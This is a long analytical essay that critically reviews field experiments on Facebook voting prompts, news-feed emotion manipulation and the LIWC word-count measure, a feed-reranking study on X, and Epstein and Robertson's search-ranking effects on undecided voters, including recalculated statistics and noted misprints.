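On the day of the 2012 presidential election, the researchers tested two parts of the system separately. One was a banner above the News Feed, with a reminder, a polling-place link, a button and the names of friends who had reported voting. The other was a story within the feed saying that particular friends had voted. In 2010, users eligible for one had also been eligible for the other. In 2012, the researchers used a 2 × 2 design, randomly assigning each user to one of four groups. About 96% of users were eligible for both, 2% for only the banner, 1% for only the stories and 1% for neither.

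The article's count of about 254 million eligible accounts includes many that nobody used that day. AAAS's *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015), the abstract of an earlier talk, gives a much smaller number for 2010 and 2012 combined. The team used voter files from the same 13 states to match 15,060,897 accounts to voting records.

About a third of the matched users did not log in on election day. The researchers had excluded such users in 2010 but could not do so again, because Facebook had sent some people in the banner group a phone notification about the election. The notification brought in users who would otherwise have stayed away, so the people who logged in from the banner group were no longer comparable with those who logged in from the other groups, and the researchers found that their ages differed. They therefore compared everyone by randomly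 assigned group, including people who did not open Facebook that day, which makes the measured effect smaller.

Turnout was 74.08% among the 14.5 million matched users in the group eligible to see both and 73.91% among the 150,139 in the group that could see neither. This unadjusted difference of 0.17 points was not statistically significant. After adjusting for past voting, the difference was 0.24 points and statistically significant.

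Adjusting the result for voting history after the fact is legitimate. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but a particular control group can still end up with slightly more habitual voters, who would raise its turnout and hide part of the message's effect. Comparing people with the same voting history removes this problem without creating another, because a message in 2012 cannot change whether someone voted in 2010. Adjusting for whether people logged in would have been a mistake, because the message affected whether they did.

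The result is still fragile. The adjustment only narrowed the interval from 0.45 to 0.41 points wide, so the result became significant mainly because the estimate moved up. The new interval starts at 0.03, just above zero. The article doesn't mention a preregistered plan for this analysis, although past voting is such an obvious thing to adjust for that it would be unfair to suspect the team of searching for an adjustment that made the result significant. Estimated separately, the effects of the banner and the stories were 0.12 and 0.10 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

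The two trials are more convincing together. The adjusted 2012 effect, rescaled to people who logged in, is 0.35 percentage points, close to the 0.39 from 2010. Even with the unadjusted 2012 figure, rescaled the same way, the precision-weighted average of the two trials is about 0.32 points, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.55. The agreement is a little surprising because reminders usually do less in presidential elections, when more people vote anyway and campaigns contact the rest repeatedly.

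The team again found an effect on friends, an increase of about 0.10 points for each close friend assigned to the banner. In 99% of the permutations, the figure fell between −0.09 and +0.07. The team accounted for each person's own treatment, which addresses much of the objection that Athey and colleagues had raised. Assigning friends to the feed stories had no detectable effect on other people. However, the team counted only friends at or above the 90th percentile as close, up from the 80th in 2010, and gave no reason for the change.

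| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched users | 6.3 million | 15.1 million |
| Direct effect on turnout | 0.39 points | 0.24 points (adjusted) |
| Close friends per user | about 10 | about 5 |
| Effect per treated close friend | 0.224 points | 0.10 points |
| Estimated direct votes | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Estimated votes through friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |
| Estimated total | 340,000 | 270,000 |

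The direct effect per user was smaller in the second experiment, but the direct total rose because Facebook had more users. Friends accounted for about 80% of the overall total in the first experiment and 67% in the second. The repeat therefore supports the claim that spillover occurred, but not the original estimate of its size. The effect per friend fell by more than half, and the two experiments defined "close friend" too differently to show how much of that fall was real.

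Both trials also had much less statistical power than one would expect from their total size, because the precision of a comparison depends mostly on the smaller group. The 2010 control group contained only about 63,000 people with matched records. Facebook kept the 2012 control groups small so that most users would have the same experience on election day. If it had split the 15 million matched users evenly between the full treatment and no treatment, the margin of error would have been about 0.04 points instead of 0.22, which would have settled the question of the direct effect.

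No outside group has repeated the experiment on Facebook, and none could without the company's help. Robert Bond, Jason Jones and James Fowler worked on both trials, and both teams included Facebook employees. The 2012 team released replication data, which lets others check the calculations but not how Facebook ran the trial.

Micah Sifry's 2014 Mother Jones article *Facebook Wants You to Vote Today* reported that many users never saw the voting button in 2012. Michael Buckley, a Facebook spokesman, told Sifry that software bugs had excluded many people but that the button had still been distributed entirely at random. If so, the bugs would have reduced the button's effect without biasing it in anyone's favour. Facebook counted just over 9 million clicks on the button that election day, fewer than the roughly 12 million clicks in the 2010 social-message group. Buckley also said that different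 wordings had changed how many people clicked but not how many voted, which is another sign that clicks are a poor guide to turnout.

### A test by an outside researcher

The best-known independent experiments on social voting prompts used Facebook without the company's involvement. *Social Pressure on Social Media* (Haenschen, 2016) reports three from Texas in which people tagged their Facebook friends in posts about voting. Some posts praised the friends for voting in the past, some shamed them for not having voted yet, and others just reminded them to vote. Haenschen then looked up everyone's turnout in public records.

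In Dallas County in 2014, seven local Democratic activists tagged their friends on Facebook. Turnout was 51.9% in the control group, 67.9% among people they praised and 76.2% among people they shamed. A plain reminder did not raise turnout, which was 47.9% in that group. The effects of praise and shaming are very large for a voting appeal. Haenschen notes that face-to-face canvassing usually adds three to five points, and ordinary non-partisan mail less than one. But each group had only about 50 to 60 people, so the 24-point effect of shaming has a confidence interval of roughly 7 to 41 points.

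The second experiment, on Haenschen's own friends before a minor election in 2013, had less clear results. Praise raised early voting by about 16 percentage points and shame by about 17, but overall turnout did not differ significantly between the groups. Haenschen attributes this to a change in the design, in which half of the tagged people who had not voted early received a second post. Another possible explanation is that the posts mostly persuaded people to vote sooner.

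In the third experiment, users saw a friend praise or shame somebody else. This is closer to the 2010 Facebook experiment, where people saw that others had voted and nobody singled them out. Turnout was 30.4% among those who saw praise and between 23% and 25% in the other groups, but chance could explain the difference. Haenschen found a possible effect of praise on people with little voting history, but warned that it might have come from running several tests.

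Haenschen's work supports the idea that people are more likely to vote when others can see whether they do. It fits with earlier experiments by mail, including one in which a postcard listing the neighbours' voting records raised turnout by 8.1 points. But it does not replicate the Facebook trials, because a friend who names someone in public applies far more pressure than a banner with some familiar faces on it. The null result in Haenschen's third experiment is also not evidence against Facebook's much smaller effect. Detecting an effect of 0.4 points would take around 250,000 people per group, and that experiment had 671 in total.

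### Facebook's hard-news test

In the months before the 2012 election, Facebook also tested, without users' knowledge, whether showing them more news would affect their interest in politics and their turnout. The test became widely known through Sifry, who had seen a recorded lecture by Facebook data scientist Lada Adamic. Adamic said that her colleague Solomon Messing had changed the feeds of 1.9 million users so that news stories shared by their friends appeared near the top. Self-reported turnout among less frequent Facebook users was 64% without the change and more than 67% with it. Facebook took the video down after Sifry asked about the work, and said it wanted to protect the findings until Messing could publish them.

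Messing's account, an undated chapter titled *Social News and Civic Engagement*, confirms the test but gives smaller numbers. From 26 August 2012, Facebook slightly boosted news links in the feeds of 1.12 million randomly chosen users and left the feeds of another 560,000 unchanged. Sifry's 1.9 million may include the users with unchanged feeds and a third group, for whom Facebook ranked news lower and whom Messing left out of the analysis. The boost applied to all links to news sites, including sport and entertainment. Among users who later answered a survey, it increased the number of political and public-affairs items in the top three feed positions by about 40% over 72 days.

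In that survey, 70.9% of people with the boosted feed said they had voted, compared with 68.9% of those without it. That two-point difference is about five times the effect of the 2010 notice, though more than two months of extra news could plausibly have a larger effect than one message. Only 1% of the people Facebook invited took part, about 12,000, and they were more active on the site and more political than other users. Response rates were similar with and without the boost, which makes the two groups easier to compare. A bigger problem is that people who have read more about an election may be more inclined to claim they voted. Unlike the teams behind the other two Facebook trials, Messing did not check the answers against voting records.

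The survey also asked about health care, gun control, federal spending, abortion and same-sex marriage, which are closer to people's values than anything in the two voting trials. Among people who identified with neither party, those with the boosted feed gave answers that were 0.11 points more liberal on a scale from zero to five. Messing suggests that they may have been forming opinions from the stories they saw, more of which came from liberal friends than from conservative ones. The boosted feed had no detectable effect on the policy views of Democrats or Republicans, or on how people felt about Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. Messing calls the evidence "highly preliminary" and warns that the true effects may be much smaller. The survey closed within two weeks of the election, too soon to tell whether the shift lasted.

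## Whether the News Feed test changed feelings or only words

Facebook's 2012 emotion experiment very probably changed what some users wrote, though by too little for any reader to notice. It is much less clear whether it changed how anyone felt, because the researchers never asked. They used counts of emotional words to measure emotion, but later studies found almost no link between such counts and the moods people reported. A 2024 experiment on X, formerly Twitter, found that changing a feed can briefly alter how angry and sad people say they are, but it dealt with hostile political posts rather than friends' posts about their good and bad days.

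### What Facebook withheld and what the researchers counted

Kramer and colleagues ran two parallel experiments, one on friends' positive posts and one on their negative posts. They sorted the posts with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), software that compares a text with fixed lists of words. A post counted as positive if it had at least one word from the positive list, and as negative if it had at least one from the negative list. This made 46.8% of posts positive and 22.4% negative. A post could be both, and Kramer later told Galen Panger, then a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, that he did not know how many were both.

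Depending on their user ID, users in the treatment groups had between a 10% and a 90% chance of missing any particular emotional post. A post was omitted only from a single viewing of the feed, so it could appear in a later one. It also stayed visible on the friend's own page, and direct messages were unaffected. Exposure therefore fell by less than the percentages suggest. The paper doesn't report by how much, or how many users were near 10% and how many near 90%.

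Removing posts from a feed might affect people regardless of what the posts contain. Each experiment therefore had a control group that lost a similar number of posts at random. The experiments could not share a control group because positive posts were about twice as common as negative ones. A user with a 10% chance of missing each positive post lost 4.68% of the feed, while a user with the same chance of missing each negative post lost 2.24%.

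The experiment measured the percentage of positive and of negative words in each person's own status updates that week. The groups had not differed on either measure the week before. The main analysis gave more weight to users who had more posts withheld from their feeds. About 155,000 people in each group posted at least once that week, or roughly 620,000 in all. The other nearly 70,000 users contributed nothing to the word counts.

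### Four small effects and two misprints

| Posts withheld | Words counted | Change in share of words | t | d as printed | d implied by t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.1 points | −5.63 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 points | 2.71 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 points | −5.51 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 points | 2.19 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

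The t statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value of about 2 is the usual threshold for significance. With two groups of equal size, the effect size d is roughly twice t divided by the square root of the total number of people. Each experiment had about 310,000 people. Three of the four printed d values match this formula. The fourth is printed as 0.001 but should be about 0.01, and Kramer and colleagues repeat the mistake twice in their closing discussion.

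The other misprint is a p-value. The paper reports p < 0.003 for the rise in positive words when negative posts were withheld, but a t of 2.19 corresponds to a p of about 0.03. That is weak evidence when a study runs four tests, since a common correction would require a p below 0.0125. The other three results meet that threshold.

The 689,003 users wrote 122 million words during the week, or about 177 each. At that rate, the loss of one positive word per thousand words written comes to about one word for every six people.

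Gelman (2014), in *If you do an experiment with 700,000 participants*, warns that an effect of +0.02 in one place and time could well be −0.02 in another. The huge sample makes the estimate precise for people who used Facebook in English during one week in January 2012, but the result could still differ in another country or season.

People also wrote fewer words, 96.7% of the control group's total when the software withheld positive posts and 99.7% when it withheld negative ones. The larger drop was about six words per person. At the usual rate of positive words, writing six fewer words would remove roughly as many positive words as the decline in their share did. Withholding positive posts thus affected how much people wrote at least as much as it affected their tone.

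The statistics for this result are odd. The paper gives a test score of −4.78 for the 3.3% drop and −7.22 for the 0.3% drop, but the groups were about the same size, so the larger drop should have the score further from zero. The analysis also used Poisson regression, which overstates certainty when some people write far more than others unless researchers correct for it, and the paper mentions no correction. The drop may well be real, but its size is less reliable than the effects in the table.

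The analysis included only people who posted, so if withholding posts made some people write nothing at all, their absence could also have skewed the main results. The paper's figures imply that the share of positive words varied between people with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. If 1% of users, all of whom would have been ten points more positive than average, found their feed dull and posted nothing, the group's average would fall by about 0.1 points with no change in what anyone else wrote. Kramer and colleagues give only a rounded number of posters per group, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

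### The authors' case for caring about small effects

Kramer and colleagues acknowledge in their closing paragraph that the effects are small, but argue that they still matter because the change to the feed was minimal and so much else in a person's day influences mood. They also point to Facebook's scale, citing the 2010 voting experiment, and write that even an effect size of d = 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on the site in early 2013. They suggest that the findings matter for public health too, since emotions are connected with physical well-being.

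The manipulation was larger than "minimal" suggests. If the chances of omission were spread evenly between 10% and 90%, the average user in the first experiment lost half of all positive posts, or nearly a quarter of the feed, at each viewing. The total for emotional expressions is plausible, though it is too low if the researchers calculated it from the misprinted d. But the public health argument depends on people having felt different, and a count of expressions, however large, cannot establish that they did.

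### Why people's words might have changed

Kramer and colleagues think that reading friends' posts shifted people's own feelings to match. Yarkoni offers a more ordinary explanation in his first post on the study, *In defense of Facebook*. Someone logs on to write about a great day at the beach, sees that an acquaintance's father has just died, and decides not to post. The person may not feel any sadder, but it seems wrong to celebrate in front of people who are grieving. Yarkoni thinks such decisions probably produced much of the effect, which was so small that not many people would have had to make them.

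Other evidence from Facebook suggests that people consider their audience when they share emotions. *Once more with feeling*, a company study of millions of posts that users had labelled with a feeling, found that people with larger and more diverse networks shared fewer emotions. The study was observational, so it cannot show that people's networks caused them to share less.

People may also imitate the tone or vocabulary of what they have just read without feeling the emotion, or they may repeat the text itself. An article in The Conversation suggests that copied text or sarcasm could produce a change this small. Sarcasm is an unlikely explanation because it should be equally common in the treatment and control groups. Copying is more plausible because users cannot pass on a cheerful message that the software has withheld from them.

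Kramer and colleagues reply that imitation cannot explain the whole pattern. When the software withheld negative posts, people wrote more positive words, even though nobody had added positive posts to imitate. Panger answers that removing one kind of post raises the proportion of the other. Out of 100 posts, about 47 are positive, 22 negative and 31 neutral, if none is both positive and negative. If half of the positive posts are withheld, about 77 posts remain, and the negative share rises from 22% to 29%. A user who imitated that feed's general tone would write fewer positive words and more negative ones, as the experiment found. The argument against imitation also rests on the two weakest effects in the table, one of which has the misprinted p-value.

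"Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks" also argues that users were not simply reacting to their friends' news. If they had been, withholding negative posts should have had a larger effect than withholding positive ones, because bad news usually provokes a stronger reaction. The two effects were about the same size. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it doesn't help show whether users were being tactful or imitating their friends.

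The dispute matters because Facebook used the experiment to answer the worry that friends' happy posts make people feel worse about their own lives. In 2014 its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, wrote that the company's research indicated that people respond positively to positive posts from friends. Panger considers this reassurance unfounded. Withholding happy posts might have reduced envy but also made the feed gloomier, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Envy is also unlikely to show up in status updates, because a person who envies a friend's holiday probably won't tell that friend.

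Envy could even produce the same result as contagion. *Emotion in Social Media* (Panger, 2017) cites research by Hanna Krasnova and colleagues in Germany, who found that people who felt envy while browsing Facebook were more likely to post flattering photos and updates of their own. In that case, happy posts would lead to more happy posts from people who felt worse, and Facebook would look successful if judged by a count of positive words.

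### Whether emotion words reveal how people feel

Kramer and colleagues justified using LIWC by saying that its scores correlate with self-reported and physiological measures of well-being, and that earlier research on emotional expression had used it. Panger checked the three studies they cited as support. The first tracked positive and negative words on Twitter by time of day but gave no evidence that tweets match feelings. The second relied on an earlier analysis by Kramer of 1,341 Facebook users, whose LIWC scores correlated at only 0.17 with their life satisfaction. In the third, by Guillory and others, LIWC could not distinguish groups expressing negative emotion from those expressing neutral emotion.

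Panger then ran a more direct test with 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users. For a week they answered short surveys about how they felt at that moment, typically completing more than 20. Afterwards they submitted their ten most recent posts and rated the emotions in each. These ratings had a low to moderate correlation with how people had felt during the week, so the posts contained some information about mood.

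LIWC, the word-counting software used in the News Feed test, measured very little of what users felt. On Facebook, its scores had a correlation of 0.19 with users' own ratings of single posts, and 0.27 when Panger combined each person's posts. The correlation with everyday feelings was 0.09, which chance could explain. For happiness it was 0.07 and for sadness 0.01. The Twitter results were just as weak.

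Short posts are part of the problem because a single misread word could decide the score. The median Facebook post in Panger's sample had eight words, of which one was on an emotion list. Panger gives the example of a similar program that measures the mood of Twitter from word lists. It recorded the final episode of the television series *Lost* as a low point for the United States, apparently because "lost" counts as a negative word. LIWC may have done somewhat better in the 2012 experiment, which had nearly 200 words for each person who posted, compared with a median of 52 in Panger's combined Facebook posts.

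Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, reached a similar conclusion from four studies of young adults. People's reports of how they felt through the day did not predict their use of emotion words on Facebook, nor did their use of those words predict how they later felt. But human judges' ratings of how emotional the same posts were consistently predicted how the writers felt. Facebook posts evidently contain some information about mood that human readers can detect but word counts measure poorly.

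A defender of the experiment could reply that it compared averages over hundreds of thousands of people, so errors about individuals should mostly cancel out. Word counts do sometimes give plausible results for large groups. Facebook once published a national happiness index based on LIWC, which peaked at Thanksgiving and Christmas and hit a low on the day Michael Jackson died. Scores from the program that misread *Lost* have a correlation of 0.51 with a survey measure of well-being across the 50 US states. A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2022) adds that emotions are partly social and that people influence one another by expressing them. On that view, a change in what people express is worth studying even if their private feelings stay the same.

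Events such as Christmas and a celebrity's death change what people think they ought to say as well as how they feel, so a shift in emotion words around them doesn't show that the words track feeling. Kross and colleagues used simulations to test whether larger samples would help. With enough observations, emotion words were significantly related to feelings, but in three of the six models the relationship was the opposite of what theory predicts. More data can therefore make a misleading relationship look reliable. Randomisation gives good reason to think that the feed caused the change in words, but not that the words meant what the researchers took them to mean.

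The weakness of LIWC also undermines the sceptics who cite the tiny d as proof that Facebook could not affect anyone's mood, because a poor measure makes a real effect look smaller. If the true correlation between word counts and feelings were 0.09, and the whole change in words came from a change in feelings, a d of 0.02 in words would imply a d of about 0.2 in feelings, which is small but not trivial by Cohen's standards. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, and feelings may not have changed at all. But the published effect sizes measure word use, so they don't set an upper limit on the change in feelings.

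### The missing replication

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the experiment. As with the voting experiment, an outside team would need Facebook's help. Platforms rarely give such help, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Kramer and colleagues offered anonymised results on request. Those would let someone correct the misprints and check whether the groups differed in how many people posted, but not find out whether the effect would appear again.

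*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello and colleagues, 2014) is the closest thing to a second result. The team, which included Kramer and another Facebook employee, also concluded that emotional expressions spread between friends on the site. They found that positive expressions spread more than negative ones, whereas the News Feed experiment found no difference. Because the study also measured expressions, it adds little about whether feelings changed. According to its disclosure statement, Facebook will work with researchers who want to replicate published findings, but no repeat of the News Feed test seems to have resulted.

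Panger's surveys provide an indirect check. If feelings passed easily from posts to readers, people's moods while browsing should resemble the posts. Facebook posts were on average more positive than the daily lives of the people who wrote them, yet people felt slightly less positive while browsing Facebook than at other times, by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. The posts were also more energetic than daily life, while people browsing were less active and more bored. Panger concludes that contagion has little power on social media. The evidence is suggestive at best, because people choose when to browse. Someone who opens Facebook when tired will report being tired, and the surveys could miss a small lift in mood from friends' good news.

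Other researchers have tested Facebook's effects by randomly assigning people to use it or not, then asking them how they felt. In a Danish experiment by Morten Tromholt, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported better moods and more satisfaction with life than people who carried on as usual. In another experiment, people felt worse after 20 minutes on Facebook than after other activities. These results make it more plausible that the site can influence mood, but they cannot show whether posts caused the effect, or which ones did. Participants also knew whether they were using Facebook, and what they expected from a week without it may have influenced their answers.

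### A feed experiment that asked about feelings

Jeffrey Hancock, the senior author of the 2014 paper, later helped run an experiment that avoided several of its problems. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the feeds of X users during the US presidential campaign and asked them how they felt. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and Science published the final version in late 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

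The researchers worked without the platform's help. Consenting participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to the team's server. There a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, checked political posts for hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. It scored each post on eight attitudes, such as distrust of others and support for partisan violence, and the researchers targeted posts that expressed at least four. The server returned a reordered feed within about three seconds.

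The experiment lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. Their feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, one treatment group had hostile posts pushed far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. Another treatment group saw about 11 extra hostile posts a day, chosen to match the user's political side, which raised exposure by 23%. Occasionally, a yellow post appeared in the feed with a slider from 0 to 100 for participants to rate how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt, or how warmly they felt towards the other party.

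| Change relative to control | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, during browsing | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, during browsing | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Warmth to the other party, during browsing | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth to the other party, day after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |

All eight changes were statistically significant, while feelings of calm and excitement did not change detectably. A five-point change is a fifth of the distance between "none at all" (0) and "a little" (25) on the slider. The effect is modest, but it is a change in what people said they felt, which the Facebook experiment could not measure. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no impact on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made, so it is unlikely that many were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

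The result shows that the order of a feed can influence emotions, but it does not replicate Facebook's finding. A post attacking the other party can anger readers through what it reports, whatever its author's mood, so the change may not have been contagion. The researchers also did not withhold or add friends' happy news, the content at issue in Facebook's claim about positive posts. Piccardi and colleagues did not examine whether angrier participants wrote angrier posts, so their study cannot show whether a change in feelings of this size would have appeared in LIWC counts.

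The timing of the questions also matters, because the slider appeared just after the position of a hostile post. People with an unaltered feed had often just read that post and people in the reduced-exposure group had not, so the answers reflect reactions within moments of reading. When the team asked the next day how often participants had felt various emotions while using social media that week, the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers think the emotional effects were probably short-lived. The gap of about two points in feelings towards the other party, however, was still there the day after the feeds returned to normal. The study did not follow participants any longer.

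## How far search rankings move undecided voters

Epstein and Robertson found in experiments that reordering search results could change whom people would vote for. When Americans chose between two Australian politicians they had barely heard of, biased rankings moved a net 19 or so people in every 100 to the favoured candidate. Among Indian voters during a real campaign, the figure was about 4 in 100. Both numbers are well below the percentages people usually quote from this research, mainly because of how the researchers calculate their main measure. The experiments did not test whether Google has ever ranked results to favour a candidate, and independent audits have only partly answered that question.

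### What participants saw

The 2015 paper, which Epstein reprinted in full as an appendix to his 2023 Senate testimony, describes three small experiments and two large ones. Each small experiment paid 102 people from the San Diego area $25 each to use the mock search engine in a laboratory. The fourth experiment had 2,100 participants from all 50 US states, who were paid $1 each to take part online through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The fifth had 2,150 participants in India.

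The rivals in the Australian election were Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Independent raters scored the 30 web pages by how strongly they favoured each candidate. Each biased list began with the pages most favourable to one candidate, followed by neutral pages and then those most favourable to the other. Each page of results showed six links, so people who read only the first page of a biased list saw one side's case. Most participants spent the majority of their time on that first page. The average search lasted nearly 11 minutes in San Diego, about five minutes online and less than five in India.

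A quarter of the people who saw biased lists in the first experiment seemed to notice the bias. The researchers then tried to hide it by moving one page that favoured the rival into fourth place, or into third place in the third experiment. Nobody in the third experiment appeared to notice the bias, and only 0.5% did in the Indian experiment.

These figures probably understate how many people noticed the bias. To avoid suggesting bias with a leading question, Epstein and Robertson asked whether anything about the results had "bothered" participants, then searched the written comments for words such as "biased". This method can miss many people who are aware of the bias. In a later experiment, reported in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues used a banner above the results to tell people that the ranking favoured a named candidate,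 but the same method still counted only 21.5% of them as aware of the bias.

### What vote manipulation power counts

The first San Diego experiment is small enough to work through by hand.

| List favoured | People | Supporters of that candidate before | Supporters after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillard | 34 | 8 | 22 |
| Abbott | 34 | 23 | 24 |
| Both groups | 68 | 31 | 46 |

The favoured candidates started with 31 supporters among the 68 participants and gained 15 more. Vote manipulation power (VMP) is this net gain as a percentage of the original supporters, here 48% (15 of 31), not the percentage of participants who changed their minds. As a share of all participants, the net gain was 22%.

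Computer scientist Katharina Zweig argues in *Watching the watchers* that VMP exaggerates the effect because it adds shifts towards opposite candidates. Anyone rigging a real search engine would favour only one. She therefore rejects the formula that turns VMP into a winning margin.

She is right that VMP is easy to misread, but it is large because the researchers divide by the number of original supporters, who make up only about half of the participants. Adding the groups together doesn't make it large, because the calculation adds their original supporters as well as their gains, which gives a kind of average.

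Suppose two groups have n people each, and half of each group initially supports the candidate its list will favour. That makes n original supporters in total. If a share s of all 2n people then switches to the favoured candidate, on balance, the gain is 2sn people:

VMP = 2sn ÷ n = 2s

Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the winning margin also changes by 2s. The formula W = i × u × VMP is therefore correct for two candidates, provided that its other inputs are right. However, Epstein and Robertson explain the formula incorrectly when they define VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. That proportion is s, which is half of VMP.

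Combining the groups also cancels out a general drift towards Gillard, an advantage that Zweig overlooks. In the large American experiment, Gillard gained 172 supporters in the group of 700 whose list favoured her, while Abbott gained only 88 in his. But Gillard also gained 44 supporters in the control group, so reading the pages seems to have helped her whatever their order. Without that drift, the biased rankings added about 18 points to Gillard's support and 19 to Abbott's. Zweig objects that the researchers did not use the control group as a baseline, and takes the gap between 172 and 88 as a sign that the effect depends heavily on the candidate. The drift adds to the effect in one group and subtracts from it in the other, so it cancels out when the two are averaged.

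### The Indian experiment and the figures of 20% and 80%

The participants in India were English-speaking voters who had not yet cast their ballots. The lists favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no control group. Participants knew these politicians well. Their average familiarity was between 7.7 and 8.5 on a ten-point scale, compared with under 2 for the Australian politicians in the American experiments.

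| List favoured | People | Supporters before | Supporters after | Gain as share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi | 709 | 115 | 144 | 4.1% |
| Kejriwal | 688 | 183 | 199 | 2.3% |
| Modi | 753 | 430 | 462 | 4.2% |
| All groups | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 3.6% |

VMP is 77 divided by 728, or 10.6%. The gain of 77 people is 3.6% of all participants, which Zweig gives as 3% because she rounds before averaging. VMP is about three times the share who switched because, with three candidates, only about a third of participants initially support the one their list favours. Zweig illustrates how this can confuse readers with an invented example in which each candidate starts with 200 supporters in a group of 600 and rises to 420 when favoured. VMP is then 110%, which cannot be a share of voters.

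The effect in India was real but modest. The published confidence interval, from 8.3% to 12.8%, is a little too narrow because it treats VMP as a simple proportion of the 728 original supporters, when 133 people moved to the favoured candidate and 56 moved away. An interval that allows for movement in both directions runs from about 7% to 14%, well above zero.

Familiarity with the candidates probably explains some of the difference from the American results. In the large American experiment, VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. The choice of pages may also have mattered, because Epstein and Robertson admit that they had a limited understanding of Indian politics when they picked them. Late in the campaign they hired a local consultant and adjusted the order. VMP was 9.5% before the change and 12.3% after it, but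 the intervals overlap, and people who were still undecided late in the campaign may have differed from those who took part earlier.

Zweig traces the paper's headline figure of "20% or more" to a second calculation for India. The researchers removed the 56 people who had started with the favoured candidate and then left, and recalculated VMP without them:

(77 + 56) ÷ (728 − 56) = 133 ÷ 672 = 19.8%

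They reasoned that a search company could recognise voters likely to react against a biased ranking and show them something else. But the researchers identified these people only after seeing how they had reacted, whereas a company would have to predict the reaction. Removing everyone who moved away from the favoured candidate also creates an apparent effect where none exists. If the rankings had no effect, but 56 people switched to the favoured candidate and another 56 switched away for unrelated reasons, the true VMP would be zero. Dropping those who switched away would raise it to 8.3%.

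The American experiments produced VMPs well above 20%, so the headline figure is accurate for candidates people know almost nothing about. The evidence doesn't support the paper's claim that at least 20% "should be relatively easy to achieve in real elections", even with the optimised and targeted rankings it describes.

Epstein has also said that rankings can shift up to 80% of voters in some demographic groups. This figure comes from moderate Republicans in the large American experiment, although Zweig attributes it to the Indian one. Its confidence interval, from 62.5% to 97.5%, implies that only about 20 moderate Republicans initially supported the candidate favoured by the rankings. The highest Indian figure, 72.7% for unemployed men from Kerala, could reflect a rise from 11 supporters to 19.

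With groups this small, a few people can change the result greatly. Epstein and Robertson compared many overlapping groups, which they call somewhat arbitrary, and reported the extremes. Some of those extremes would have looked striking by chance even if everyone were equally easy to influence. Testing whether moderate Republicans are unusually susceptible would require a new, larger sample of them.

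### The margin a biased ranking could overturn

The choice of VMP makes a large difference to the margin that a search company could supposedly overturn. As in Epstein and Robertson's own example, let 80% of voters be online and 10% of those be undecided. With the VMP of 37.1% from the large American experiment:

W = 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.371 ≈ 3.0%

The Indian VMP of 10.6% cannot go straight into this formula, because there were three candidates. If the same 3.6% of undecided voters switched in a two-candidate race, VMP would be 7.2%:

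W = 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.072 ≈ 0.6%

A biased ranking could therefore reverse a two-point defeat if voters responded like the Americans, but not if they responded like the Indians. Epstein and Robertson say that W in a three-person race is between 75% and 100% of its two-person value, which is right if the same share of voters switches in both races. But applying that range to a calculation that uses 10.6% gives 0.64% to 0.85%, while the real shift in India implies 0.43% to 0.57%.

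Both estimates fall further if, as Brookings objected, some undecided voters never look up the candidates. If only half of these voters look them up, W also falls by half.

### Repeats by the same researchers

The most informative replication is the 2017 study that tested warnings. Shortly before the 2015 British election, Epstein and colleagues recruited 3,600 people, 86% of them in the United States, to compare David Cameron and Ed Miliband using the same procedure as before. One third saw no warning, one third saw a warning banner, and the rest saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which politician it favoured.

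| Experiment | VMP | Net share who switched |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego, first | 48.4% | 22.1% |
| San Diego, second | 63.3% | 27.9% |
| San Diego, third | 36.7% | 16.2% |
| United States, online | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| India | 10.6% | 3.6% |
| 2017, no warning | 39.0% | 19.1% |
| 2017, banner | 22.1% | 11.0% |
| 2017, banner and labels | 13.8% | 6.5% |

Without a warning, the result was almost the same as in the earlier online experiment, though the election and the web pages were different. This is good evidence that the effect is reliable when people recruited online choose between unfamiliar politicians, but it does not show how British voters would respond. Epstein and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound because they used the most biased pages they could find, and participants could not change the search query or consult other sources.

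The warnings worked at least partly by changing what people read. When labels appeared beside the results, participants spent more time on lower-ranked pages and paid noticeably more attention at the 16th result, where the list switched from one candidate to the other. The researchers suggest that people may also have resisted the favoured candidate because they resented the attempt to influence them.

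Epstein and colleagues say that only alternating the results eliminated the effect completely. But the alternating list was the experiment's control condition and favoured neither candidate, so it had no bias that could push people in one direction. Alternating the results is still a reasonable practical suggestion, since it puts both candidates on the first page.

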